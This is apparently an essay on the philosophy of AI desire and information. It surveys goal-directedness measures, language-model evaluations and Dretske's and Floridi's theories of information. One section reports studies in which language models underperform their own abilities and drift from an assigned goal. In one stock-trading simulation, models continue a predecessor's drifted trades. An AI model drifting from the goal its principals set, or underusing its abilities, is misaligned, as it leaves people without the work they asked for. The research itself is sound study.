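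Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the hypothesis is that it values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. We cannot predict from this that it will always go towards the cheese, because it may pursue its goal imperfectly. So for each level of success the mouse could achieve, the method predicts the most random behaviour that would achieve it, and then picks the level whose prediction best fits the mouse's behaviour. Here the best prediction is an 80% chance of going towards the cheese.

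The method scores a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. Here the score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Someone who knew nothing about the goal would give each direction an even chance and score ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions, and one that moved at random would have a goal-directedness of 0.

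A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. We can predict its behaviour perfectly by supposing that it cares about cheese, provided we allow it, like the anti-rational agent, to do the opposite of what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but for simplicity they do not. We can therefore use their measure to judge how unlikely it is that a result was an accident, but we need a further assumption to say whether the system wanted it.

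The measure also doesn't always separate final from instrumental goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If money is the only way to get a house, someone who reliably earns money will score at least as high for money as for houses. To find out which she wants for its own sake, we would have to see what she does when money no longer buys houses.

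Rajcic and Søgaard raise a different problem, which arises when there is no cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese does no better than one wandering about. Both score zero on the measure, because a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. But a mouse can want cheese when there isn't any, and this feature of desire is what led us to specify goals intentionally. MacDermott and colleagues have an answer, which is that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal and does not show that the goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude, more strongly, that goal-directedness is not an objective property and only reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

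The choice of outcome matters too. Almost anything is perfectly directed towards performing its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that we would learn little from measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces. (A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives.) Researchers have instead given language models tasks in simple worlds, where there is something to achieve besides producing text.

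### What language models do with a goal

A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

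For example, if towers built at random averaged 15 cm and a model able to reach 18 cm reached only 17 cm, it would score two thirds.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off, so it needed several to be confident. They also gave the model a separate task of only estimating one block's height, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated how tall its towers would have been if it had measured that carefully in the full task.

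Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. The models ranked in much the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

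These results don't necessarily mean that the models only half wanted to build the tower. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only the goal in the instructions, and that a model's developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short. A model that wanted both a tall tower and a short answer might behave like one that didn't much care about the tower. So might a model that mistakenly believed one measurement was enough, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark is evidence against that explanation for that model.

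Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid like the one described above. The model received a complete map in text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, so the model was not simply relying on a habit such as going right.

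They also added a key and a locked door. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 trials. Then they removed the door and left the key where it was. If getting the key had been only a subgoal, the model should now have ignored it, but it picked up the key in 17% of trials. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of trials and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

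Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could mean it had acquired a weak desire for keys, or that it had the right goal and misjudged what the key was for. Its behaviour fits both explanations, as we should expect if desires and beliefs are interdependent.

They then looked for evidence, other than the model's moves, of what it took the grid to be like. They trained a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the activity inside the model. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model's position and the goal near the right squares rather than exactly on them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were best moves on the reconstructed one. These mistakes look like the computer's blunder with the rook, which was a sensible choice given a mistaken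 record.

This is a promising way out of the circle because it gives evidence about one half of the belief-desire pair that does not come from behaviour, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some wrong moves would fit a mistaken map by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in a single layer, at the places where the probe read the map, its moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. So the probe may have read traces of the map that the model was not using to choose its moves.

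Desires also tend to persist. A person who takes a detour usually still wants to reach her destination. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether models keep to their original goal under competing pressures, or after pursuing another goal as a means to it. All of them drifted to some degree, especially in long tasks, though some drifted much less than others. As the text grew longer, the models also became more likely to repeat patterns from earlier in it, which seems to explain part of the drift.

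More recent models keep to their goals better, according to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). In a simulation of stock trading, they held to the goal of maximising a fund's profits even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from its goal, they often continued in the same direction instead of returning to the original goal. They may have been continuing a pattern in the text, with no lasting goal behind it. Or they may have taken the earlier trades as evidence of what their employer now wanted, much as a new employee might.

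### Does desire need feeling or reward?

Some philosophers would deny that a system desires anything even if it keeps to its goal, chooses sensible means and drops those means when they become useless.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss characters in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character consists of a language model and a file of sentences recording its goals and experiences. One character had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers in its plans. This is enough for a desire on Stalnaker's definition, provided the character's behaviour is similarly flexible in other circumstances. It is enough for Dennett too. Others have suggested that desires also direct attention. The Smallville characters may meet that condition as well, because they consult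 their goals when deciding which events to attend to.

On the hedonic theory of desire, by contrast, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. If the characters in Smallville feel nothing, then on this theory they want nothing, even though they organise parties. Galen Strawson gave a well-known argument for separating desire from action in *Mental Reality* (1994). He imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who cannot act and are not even disposed to try. They hope for sunshine and are disappointed when it rains. If such creatures are possible, desires can exist without guiding any behaviour, and it is natural to suppose that feeling makes these states desires.

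This argument shows at most that a creature can have a desire without pursuing a goal. It does not show that a goal which guides behaviour must be accompanied by feeling to count as a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer two cases against requiring feeling. Someone may want to do her duty and take no pleasure in it. And if advanced aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. A defender of the hedonic theory can answer that the dutiful person would at least be uneasy if she failed, and that we would credit the aliens with desires only because we assumed they had feelings. The second answer seems weaker, because we could predict the aliens' behaviour and bargain with them without assuming this.

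Timothy Schroeder rejects the hedonic theory but still thinks that desire requires more than a goal. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he argues that to want something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that makes it count as a reward, where a reward is whatever drives a certain kind of learning. In humans, this learning depends on particular brain systems. On his theory, a chess program whose instructions never change has the goal of checkmate but no desire for it, because it learns nothing from winning. A program that improved by playing against itself and reinforcing the moves that led to victory would come closer to desiring checkmate.

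The reply about the aliens also applies here, since we could discover what they wanted long before we knew how they learned. Schroeder could say that this is like recognising water before knowing its chemistry, and that we might later learn that some creatures we had credited with desires had none. That would be a reason to withhold the word "desire" from the fixed chess program, but its opponent would still have no reason to expect a different move.

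## Can information be defined without a mind to read it?

Even if the chess program wants nothing, its opponent still ascribes information to it. We also speak of information where there is no player. A thermometer carries information about the temperature of a room, and the rings in a tree stump carry information about the age of the tree. If such information existed before anyone could use it, it might help explain what beliefs are. But if information exists only where someone can understand it, explaining belief in terms of information would be circular.

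On Dennett's view, a theorist who calls a brain event a signal takes out a loan of intelligence, because she assumes a reader that she will have to explain later. He accepts such loans, and recommends first ascribing content to events in the nervous system and then looking for mechanisms that respond to those events as a reader of such messages should. He says researchers in artificial intelligence already work this way, starting with the problem of getting a computer to consider the right information and make the right decisions, and finishing with a program.

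*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske 1983) summarises the theory of Fred Dretske's 1981 book. Dretske holds that information was "in this world before we got here" and was the raw material from which minds were made. He rejects the view, which he thought common among cognitive scientists, that conscious agents assign information to events that would otherwise be meaningless. That view takes the ability to interpret things for granted, and Dretske wants to explain why people have this ability when television sets, which also process information, do not. To defend his claim that information came before minds, he has to say what information is without mentioning anybody who understands it.

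### How much information, and what information

Dretske began with the mathematical theory of communication, which the engineer Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s. It measures information by the possibilities that an event rules out. An event with probability *p* generates log₂(1/*p*) bits. A fair coin that lands heads generates log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a fair die that lands on three generates log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. If a chess operator is equally likely to touch any of the 64 squares with his pen, each touch generates 6 bits.

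The theory also measures how much of this information reaches a receiver. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, imagines someone who watches a coin and shouts "Hurrah!" whenever it lands heads and "Oh no!" whenever it lands tails. The coin determines the shout, so the shout generates no new information, but it carries the coin's 1 bit to anyone in earshot. If the observer shouted at random, his shouts would carry no information about the coin. If he shouted the wrong thing one time in ten, they would carry about 0.53 bits per toss on average.

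None of these numbers specifies a content. In the endgame with the misplaced rook, a touch on b7 and a touch on b8 both generate 6 bits, though only one is a mistake. This did not trouble Shannon, who called the semantic aspects of communication "irrelevant to the engineering problem" (quoted in Adams, *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*). A telephone engineer needs averages because the line has to carry any message people might send. Dretske points out that we can average how much information messages carry but not what information they carry. If the news that his grandmother has had a stroke carries 3 bits and the news that his daughter is getting married carries 5, the average is 4 bits, but the contents of the two messages have no average.

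Psychologists tried Shannon's measure in the 1950s and got some striking results. In one experiment that Chater describes, people could reliably identify musical tones only when there were about five or fewer to choose from, a limit of about 2.2 bits, almost regardless of how far apart the tones were. But the measure did not help explain why people who know a script process its letters so differently from people who see only lines and curves. The psychologist R. N. Haber later blamed the failure on the definition of information, which took no account of what the receiver already knew.

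### Dretske's definition

Dretske kept the probabilities, dropped the averages and made room for the receiver's knowledge. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

P(*s* is F | *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1.

Here *s* is a particular thing, F is a condition it may be in, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The first half requires the signal to exclude every alternative to *s*'s being F, and the second half requires that there was an alternative to exclude. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of that, given the reading, is 1.

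This is a definition of natural information, the kind that a signal carries through a reliable connection with its source, as smoke does about fire. (It also implies that nothing false is information, which many people dispute.)

Requiring a probability of exactly 1 is demanding, but Dretske argues that any lower threshold has unacceptable results. Suppose that 0.9 were enough, and take a smudged diagram of the endgame. The diagram makes it 0.91 probable that the black rook is on b8 and 0.91 probable that the black king is on g8, so it carries both pieces of information. But if the smudges are independent, the probability that both pieces are where they seem to be is 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, so the diagram does not carry the information that the rook is on b8 *and* the king is on g8. If all ten pieces are equally smudged, the probability that the whole position is right falls to about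 0.39, and the diagram would carry the information that each piece is where it seems to be without carrying the information that they all are.

A lower threshold also conflicts with what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B happened, and B carries the information that A happened, then C should carry the information that A happened. The name comes from the fact that a perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy loses nothing of the original. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, C makes B 0.91 probable, and B makes A 0.91 probable. Each link meets the threshold, but the probability of A given C may be only about 0.83, in which case C does not carry the information that A happened. Raising the threshold to 0.99 does not help, because two links of 0.991 can give as little as 0.982.

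Dretske adds that information is supposed to be what we need to know things. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Dretske sees no reason to say you have the information that it is red, either.

We could avoid these problems by dropping the threshold and saying only how probable a signal makes each possibility, as a weather forecast does. We could then combine these probabilities and follow them along a chain of copies. But such a theory would not give the signal a content of the form *that the rook is on b8*. Dretske needs signals to have contents of this form because he wants the contents of beliefs to develop out of them.

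Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1 also has the drawback of making Shannon's quantities irrelevant, because all that matters is whether the signal excludes the alternatives. Chater concludes that Shannon's theory has little to do with the essence of Dretske's account, which he restates in ordinary propositional logic.

### Laws and coincidences

The probabilities in the definition have to reflect a lawful connection between the signal and its source. A ringing telephone carries the information that someone has dialled its number, but no information about another telephone that happens to be ringing at the same time, even if the two always rang together by coincidence. A signal can also be correct without carrying information. A stopped clock shows the right time twice a day, but Dretske observes in *The Metaphysics of Information* that nobody can learn the time from it.

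Because information depends on laws, it has some of the intentionality of belief. Suppose that all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic. A state of someone's brain might depend on whether a thing is spherical but not on whether it is plastic. The state would then carry the information that the thing is spherical but not that it is plastic, even though every sphere there is plastic. The same explanation works for the operator's pen, whose signal depends on whether he touches b7 but not on whether b7 is the wrong square.

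Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, explains that Dretske traces this feature to laws. It is a law that unsupported stones fall. Even if somebody happened to be watching whenever anything fell, it would not follow that it is a law that unsupported stones fall while somebody is watching. So a statement of law can become false when one of its terms is replaced by another that applies to the same things, and information inherits this feature from laws. Dretske does not explain why laws have it, and says that for his purposes it matters only that they do.

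He concludes that voltmeters, thermometers and radios have traces of what people take to be the mark of the mental, and that we differ from them in degree. If he is right, a thermometer, like the decaying atom, has the logical marks of intentionality without a hidden reader.

### Three orders of intentionality

If a law guarantees that whatever is F is also G, then any signal that carries the information that something is F also carries the information that it is G, but a person can believe that it is F without believing that it is G. For example, a signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, yet a child can believe that there is water in the glass without having heard of oxygen. Similarly, the sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and, if only the button can ring it, that someone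 is pressing the button. Slater notes that anyone who says "Susan is in the library" produces a signal that carries the information that the speaker is alive. Dretske describes the further pieces of information as nested in the first.

In chess, the rules and the positions of the pieces determine which moves win, lose or draw. By nesting, a reliable record of the position therefore carries the information about which move is best, even before a chess program has calculated anything. A beginner who looks at the board receives the same information as a grandmaster, but we would not predict her move by assuming she believes everything that follows from the position.

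According to Slater, Dretske's book distinguishes three orders of intentionality, depending on which contents a state can keep apart:

| Order | Contents that a state can have one without the other | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Those that go together only by coincidence | That a thing is spherical, and that it is plastic, where all the spheres happen to be plastic |
| Second | Also those that a law of nature ties together | That a glass contains water, and that it contains oxygen atoms |
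| Third | Also those that logic or mathematics ties together | That a chessboard has 64 squares, and that it has 4 × 4 × 4 squares |

Dennett's small step relies on the claim that possessing information is just as intentional as believing. If "information" means natural information as Dretske defines it, the claim is false, because natural information has only the first order of intentionality, while beliefs have all three.

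Dretske hoped to reach the higher orders without adding anything that already has a mind. He proposed selecting one piece of information from the many that a state carries. Slater describes this piece as the outermost shell, in which all the others are nested. For example, a state that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and a parallelogram. If the state carries no more specific information, its "semantic content" is that the figure is a square.

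Defining a state's semantic content as its outermost piece of information works when one piece implies another but not the reverse, as being a square implies being a rectangle. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, objects that the definition fails when each implies the other. A triangle with equal sides must have equal angles, and vice versa, so each piece of information is nested in the other. Dretske was prepared to accept that a state cannot have one such content without the other. Cohen argues that the consequence is worse, because neither piece is outermost and so neither can be the state's semantic content. Yet a schoolchild can believe that a triangle has equal sides without having considered its angles.

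Dretske uses learning to explain false beliefs, and it also gives him another way to separate contents, which is to ask what a learner has become sensitive to. Every sample of water we show a child contains oxygen atoms, but we can also test her with other things that contain them, such as rust and air. If she does not call these water, she has learned to respond to water and not to oxygen. This works for water and oxygen but not for the triangles, because nobody can show a child a triangle with equal sides and unequal angles.

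### Is the probability ever 1?

A fuel gauge can stick, and its wires can come loose. If it carries information only when its reading makes it certain that there is petrol in the tank, it seems never to carry any.

Dretske replies that we always judge a signal against conditions that we treat as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, the resistance of its leads could change, or a prankster could interfere with the needle. Communication engineers ignore such possibilities when they call a channel noiseless. If they counted every conceivable fault, no signal would carry information. Dretske compares calling a channel noiseless to calling a refrigerator empty. The refrigerator may still contain air and dust, but those do not count as contents for that purpose.

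Some unlikely possibilities do count, however. Suppose you see Jimmy come through the door, but his identical twin, Johnny, occasionally comes home at this hour. In Dretske's view, what you see does not carry the information that the person is Jimmy, and you do not know that he is.

The chess operator is a hard case for this distinction because he is part of the channel between the board and the computer. If we treat his accuracy as fixed, the pen's signal carries information about where the piece now stands whenever he enters a move correctly. But operators make mistakes, as Fritz's did against Kasparov. If a slip is a relevant possibility, as the twin is, the signal never carries information about the board, even when the operator touches the right square. The computer would then receive information only about what he had touched. Its opponent would predict the same moves whether or not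 we count slips as relevant. So the information the opponent ascribes to the computer cannot be information as Dretske defines it.

Dretske admits that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" about what we treat as fixed. He says that knowing something involves the same element, so it is no objection to explaining knowledge by information. This is a reasonable defence of his theory of knowledge, but a less convincing defence of the claim that information came before minds, because a decision about which possibilities to ignore seems to need someone to make it. Chater argues that a signal carries information only relative to an idealisation that we have chosen. He says we can move Dretske's boundary between perception and cognition almost at will by changing the idealisation.

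A defender of Dretske could compare information with speed. A passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving at a hundred miles an hour relative to the ground. We choose which speed to report, but both would be the same if nobody reported them. Similarly, we choose which conditions to hold fixed when we say what a voltmeter's needle indicates, but once we hold the spring and the leads fixed, the needle's position depends on the voltage whether or not anyone reads it. This answers the charge that information is a creation of the mind. But it also means that there is no single answer to what information a signal carries until something settles which conditions to hold fixed.

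The probabilities must also be objective. If they measured someone's confidence, the definition would presuppose a believer. Cohen takes them to be objective but sets aside problems the philosopher Barry Loewer raised about how to interpret them.

### What the receiver already knows

The definition explicitly mentions a knower only in *k*, which stands for what the receiver already knows. Cohen holds that a theory of content in natural terms must not explain it with terms such as "believes" or "true". "Knows" seems to break this rule just as plainly.

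Dretske illustrates *k* with a chess example, adapted here to a particular position. Suppose a white knight has just moved from h4. It could have gone to f3, f5, g2 or g6 if those squares were free, but you know that White's own pieces occupy g2 and g6. A signal that the knight is not on f3 therefore carries the information, for you, that it is on f5. For someone who does not know that g2 and g6 are occupied, the same signal carries only the information that the knight is not on f3.

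Dretske claims that we can eliminate *k*, the receiver's prior knowledge, by applying the definition again. You know that White has a piece on g2 because an earlier signal carried that information. If that signal relied on something else you knew, we can trace that knowledge to a still earlier signal, and so on, until we reach signals that carry information without any prior knowledge.

This shows where the information came from, but receiving information is not the same as knowing it. In *The Metaphysics of Information*, Dretske himself describes asking for directions and getting them in German, which he does not understand. He has received the information but still does not know the way. Suppose you don't understand German either, and someone had told you in German that White has pieces on g2 and g6. You would have received that information, but the signal about f3 would not help you locate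 the knight. So *k* has to contain what the receiver has understood, not merely what has reached her.

Dretske can still avoid circularity by explaining things in the right order. He defines knowledge as belief caused by information, and he has a separate theory of how states that carry information develop into beliefs. He could begin with information for which *k* is empty, use it to explain a creature's first beliefs, and only then let those beliefs contribute to the *k* of later signals. This solution depends on whether his theory of belief succeeds. The claim that information is older than minds does not, because a thermometer's reading can carry information about the temperature even if there are no knowers.

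### Has Dretske repaid the loan?

Dennett could accept that the world was full of natural information before there was anyone to use it. In Dretske's example, a novice in a laboratory sees litmus paper change colour but does not realise that the liquid is an acid. The information is there, though she cannot extract it. Dennett's point about loans concerns theorists who call an event a signal or message *for* some system. Someone can agree that the colour of the paper depends on the acidity of the liquid without calling the colour a message to anybody.

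The difference matters when neurophysiologists say what a nerve cell's activity represents. In one of Dretske's examples, a pattern of activity in certain cells of the eye carries the information that there is a sharp change of brightness, and so a line, in the light that reaches it. By Dretske's account of nesting, the pattern also carries the information that light is reaching the eye and that the cells are alive. A theorist who calls the pattern a message about a line has picked out one piece of information from many. She could justify this by showing that the rest of the visual system uses the pattern to find lines, but then she has begun to explain what the reader does, as Dennett requires of theorists who call something a message.

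So Dretske can explain, without mentioning a mind, what the theorist has borrowed, but the theorist still has to explain how a system comes to use one piece of information and ignore the rest. Dretske agrees that cognition starts with this selection. His example is a computer program that recognises the letter A. It has to discard information about each letter's size, colour and orientation, and produce the same internal state for every A. If it merely passed on all the information it received, Dretske says, it would not be recognising anything.

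## Can information be false?

Dretske's definition also implies that a signal can carry the information that the black rook is on b7 only if the rook is there. In the endgame with the misplaced rook, it is actually on b8, so the computer has no such information. This bears directly on Dennett's argument, because the spectator who correctly predicted rook to e8 did so by ascribing exactly that content to the computer.

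Dennett's phrase "information or misinformation" covers this case but leaves open whether misinformation is a kind of information. If it is, just as a false belief is a kind of belief, then possessing information is like believing. But misinformation may only pass for information, in which case possessing information would be more like knowing, since nobody can know what is false. Philosophers who take this second view accept the veridicality thesis, the claim that information must be true.

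### Decoy ducks and the information booth

Dretske holds that false information is not information, just as a decoy duck is not a duck. People often speak of false information, but he thinks this no more shows that information can be false than decoy ducks show that some ducks are not animals.

Dretske argues that to ask for information is to ask for the truth. Suppose a traveller asks at an information booth how to get from Vienna to Kirchberg am Wechsel, and the clerk wrongly tells him that it is 400 miles due north. The traveller has a legitimate complaint, and the clerk can't excuse himself by saying that the traveller asked only for information and never specified true information.

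The Informational Turn's blog post *False Information* quotes a reply by the logician Michael Dunn. If a booth in the station advertises food, customers expect it to be safe to eat, but rotten food is still food. Similarly, people who ask for information expect it to be true, but this expectation need not be part of what the word means. Dunn's reply seems right about the booth example. A traveller who asked for directions and got bad ones could also complain, even though they would still be directions.

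Dretske also says that people think information can be false because they confuse it with representation. If Judith says she was at home on the night of a crime, we know that she represented herself as being at home, but according to Dretske we don't know whether she gave us information about where she was until we find out whether what she said is true. So he accepts that a representation can be false and still have content, which is all Dennett needs for the rook on b7, though Dretske doesn't call that content information.

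### False policemen

In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2005) tests whether false information is a kind of information by asking whether the phrase can be split into two claims. "Male policeman" can be split, because a male policeman is male and is a policeman. "Good policeman" can't, because a bad person may be good at police work. "False policeman" can't either, because a false policeman is not a policeman. Floridi applies the test to the sentence "The earth has two moons." It is a proposition and it is false, so "false proposition" can be split. But he thinks it would be a mistake to say that the sentence is information about the number of the earth's moons and is also false, so "false information" fails the test, as "false policeman" does.

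Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, object that this begs the question. Whether "false information" splits depends on whether a false sentence can be information, and that is what the argument is meant to settle. They think that it can be, so for them the phrase splits without difficulty. The Informational Turn adds that "false policeman" is a poor model. Policemen are not the kind of thing that can be true, so "false" has to mean "not real" when we apply it to them. Information can be true, so there "false" may simply mean "untrue". (The post accepts the veridicality thesis all the same, but says that it needs some other support.)

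Floridi's other argument is about how information gets lost. Burning a chemistry manuscript, or shuffling all its letters, destroys the information in it. Floridi thinks that negating every true sentence, so that the manuscript contains claims such as "Water is not H₂O," destroys the information too. But if falsehoods were information, he argues, the manuscript would contain as much information as before, and nobody could ever destroy information by negating it.

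Scarantino and Piccinini reply that the amount of information may stay the same, and that this is harmless. The manuscript no longer contains the information that water is H₂O, and what replaced it is less useful to anyone who wants to learn chemistry. They compare this to replacing every truth in the manuscript with a truth from biology. The manuscript would still be entirely true and contain just as much information, but the chemistry would be gone. So we already need to distinguish losing particular information from having less of it, and the same distinction explains the negated manuscript. A reader who knew what had happened could also recover all the chemistry by removing the negations, which she could not do if the manuscript had been burned to ashes. Angere (2012), in *Review of Luciano Floridi, The Philosophy of Information*, likewise judged neither of Floridi's arguments strong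 enough.

In *Information and Misinformation* (1983), Christopher Fox argued that misinformation must be false but information need not be true. He inferred this from the verbs, holding that if someone misinforms you that it is raining, then it is not raining, but if someone informs you that it is raining, it may or may not be. Floridi doubts that we can draw conclusions about information from the act of informing. He adds that, on Fox's account, misinforming would be a way of informing, which he finds as odd as calling a lie a way of telling the truth.

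This comparison assumes that informing someone is like telling him the truth. Fox treats it as more like telling him something, which a liar also does. But Fox's premise is not obvious either, since many people would hesitate to say that the clerk informed the traveller that Kirchberg is north of Vienna, and would say "told" instead. Ordinary usage is too unsettled here to support either conclusion.

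Replying to his critics in *The Philosophy of Information*, Floridi (2010) agrees that people use "information" in many senses and does not want cognitive scientists to change how they talk. When they say that the brain processes information, they may be using the name of a part for the whole, as logicians do when they call both truth and falsehood "truth-values". He compares this usage to a supermarket putting tomatoes next to the salad although they are botanically fruit. He says that philosophers of information are being as careful as botanists, and that anyone who still dislikes the veridicality thesis can take it to be about "premium semantic information".

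A botanist can explain why she classifies tomatoes as fruit by describing how they develop from a flower. Similarly, Floridi explains why he requires information to be true by saying that the requirement helps with other problems, such as how information is related to knowledge and a paradox about contradictions.

### Too informative to be true

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap gave the first detailed theory of the information in sentences in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005). They measured the information in a sentence by how improbable it is, using the formula that Shannon's theory applies to events, so a sentence with probability *p* contains log₂(1/*p*) bits. On this measure, "The black rook is on b7" contains the same amount of information wherever the rook is. But "The black rook is on b7 and is not on b7"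 has a probability of 0, so it contains infinitely many bits. They accepted this result, saying that a contradiction "is too informative to be true" and that information in their sense does not imply truth.

Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, names this paradox as one of the problems that motivated Floridi's theory. If information has to be true, a contradiction contains none. But the weaker requirement that information be consistent would also exclude contradictions, and it would still allow the claim that there is a black rook on b7.

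Other philosophers measure information by how close a sentence comes to the whole truth. This also avoids the paradox, and it allows some false sentences to contain information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a caterer is preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. The false estimate that 201 people will attend is more informative than the true estimate that between 100 and 200 will. Floridi grants that a false estimate can be more useful than a vague truth when we know the estimate's margin of error, but he still denies that the estimate is information. His reason can't be that the estimate fails to guide action, since it guides the caterer well.

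### Spots, bus bells and doorbells

Scarantino and Piccinini think that the veridicality thesis is appealing partly because people confuse two kinds of meaning, which the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished in 1957. One is natural meaning. If a patient's spots mean measles in this sense, Grice held, then he has measles. The other is non-natural meaning, which can come from a convention, as when three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this if the driver rang by mistake and the bus is half empty. Scarantino and Piccinini distinguish natural from non-natural information along the same lines, and argue that neither requires truth.

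Their claim about natural information is the more surprising one, because Grice and Dretske both treated the natural kind as true by definition. Scarantino and Piccinini require only that a signal make something more probable. On their account, *s*'s being F carries natural information about *o*'s being G only if

P(*o* is G | *s* is F) > P(*o* is G | *s* is not F).

In their example, *s* is a doorbell, F is ringing, and *o* is G when there is a visitor at the door. They give no figures, but we can imagine 1,000 five-minute periods. A visitor comes to the door in 20 of them, and 19 of these visitors ring while the other one knocks. In 5 of the remaining 980 periods, children ring the bell and run away. The bell therefore rings in 24 periods, and there is a visitor in 19 of those, so the probability of a visitor given a ring is 19/24, or about 0.79. Without a ring it is 1/976, or about 0.001.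 Because a visitor is much more probable when the bell rings, the bell carries natural information about a visitor. It does so on every ring, including the five caused by children.

This kind of information comes in degrees. If children rang and ran away in 171 of the periods, a ring would raise the probability of a visitor only to 19/190, or 0.10. The bell would still carry some information about visitors, although usually nobody would be there. Scarantino and Piccinini argue that such imperfect connections explain most behaviour. An animal is better off running from the sound of a predator, even though it will sometimes run from something harmless that sounds the same.

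It is less clear that any of this amounts to false information. When the children ring, what the bell carries is the information that there is *probably* a visitor, and that is true, given how often rings come from visitors. Scarantino and Piccinini accept this. They agree with Dretske that a signal can carry the natural information *that* there is a visitor only if there is one, and say that it can carry information *about* there being a visitor even if there isn't. They point out that Dretske drew the same distinction in his 1981 book, where he wrote that information about a thing comes in degrees but that the information that it is F does not. His theory therefore commits him only to the truth of information that something is so. (His remark about decoy ducks also concerned only what he called the nuclear sense of "information", and he allowed that the word has other uses.)

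Dennett needs a that-clause, because the spectator ascribes to the computer the content *that the black rook is on b7*. Information about the rook's being on b7 can't replace that content, as the doorbell example shows. A ring raises the probability of a visitor from 0.001 to 0.79, but it also raises the probability that children have just run away from 0 to 5/24, or about 0.21. By the formula, the same ring can carry information about both a visitor and a prank, although in these figures the two never occur together. A person who hears the bell and believes that there is a visitor is wrong if it was the children. The bell isn't mistaken in that case, because its ring doesn't represent either possibility as the true one.

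### Information as representation

Non-natural information can be false in the full sense. If the driver rings three times on an almost empty bus, the rings carry the false information that the bus is full. A map can show buried treasure in the wrong place, and someone at a card table can tell you that your opponent has an ace when he doesn't. For Scarantino and Piccinini, to carry non-natural information is to represent something, and representations can, by definition, be wrong.

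They argue that scientists need a notion of information that can be false. Psychologists study how people come to believe false information, and one paper they cite found that older adults were more likely to do so than younger ones. If the veridicality thesis were true of non-natural information, it would be incomplete to describe cognition as information processing. Cognition would also be misinformation processing, a different activity that most cognitive scientists had failed to notice. The same would apply to computer science, since computers handle false data in the same way as true data. Floridi can answer that these scientists use "information" for both true and false contents, as he says logicians use "truth-value" for both truth and falsity. But he would then be conceding that the sciences of mind need a concept that covers both, whatever they call it.

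Scarantino and Piccinini also argue from computer programs. A computer stores both instructions and data as strings of digits, and the same string can serve as either. If instructions, which are neither true nor false, can carry information, it is hard to see why false data cannot. This argument is weaker than the one from usage, because Floridi sets instructions aside at the start as a different kind of information and claims only that information describing how things are must be true.

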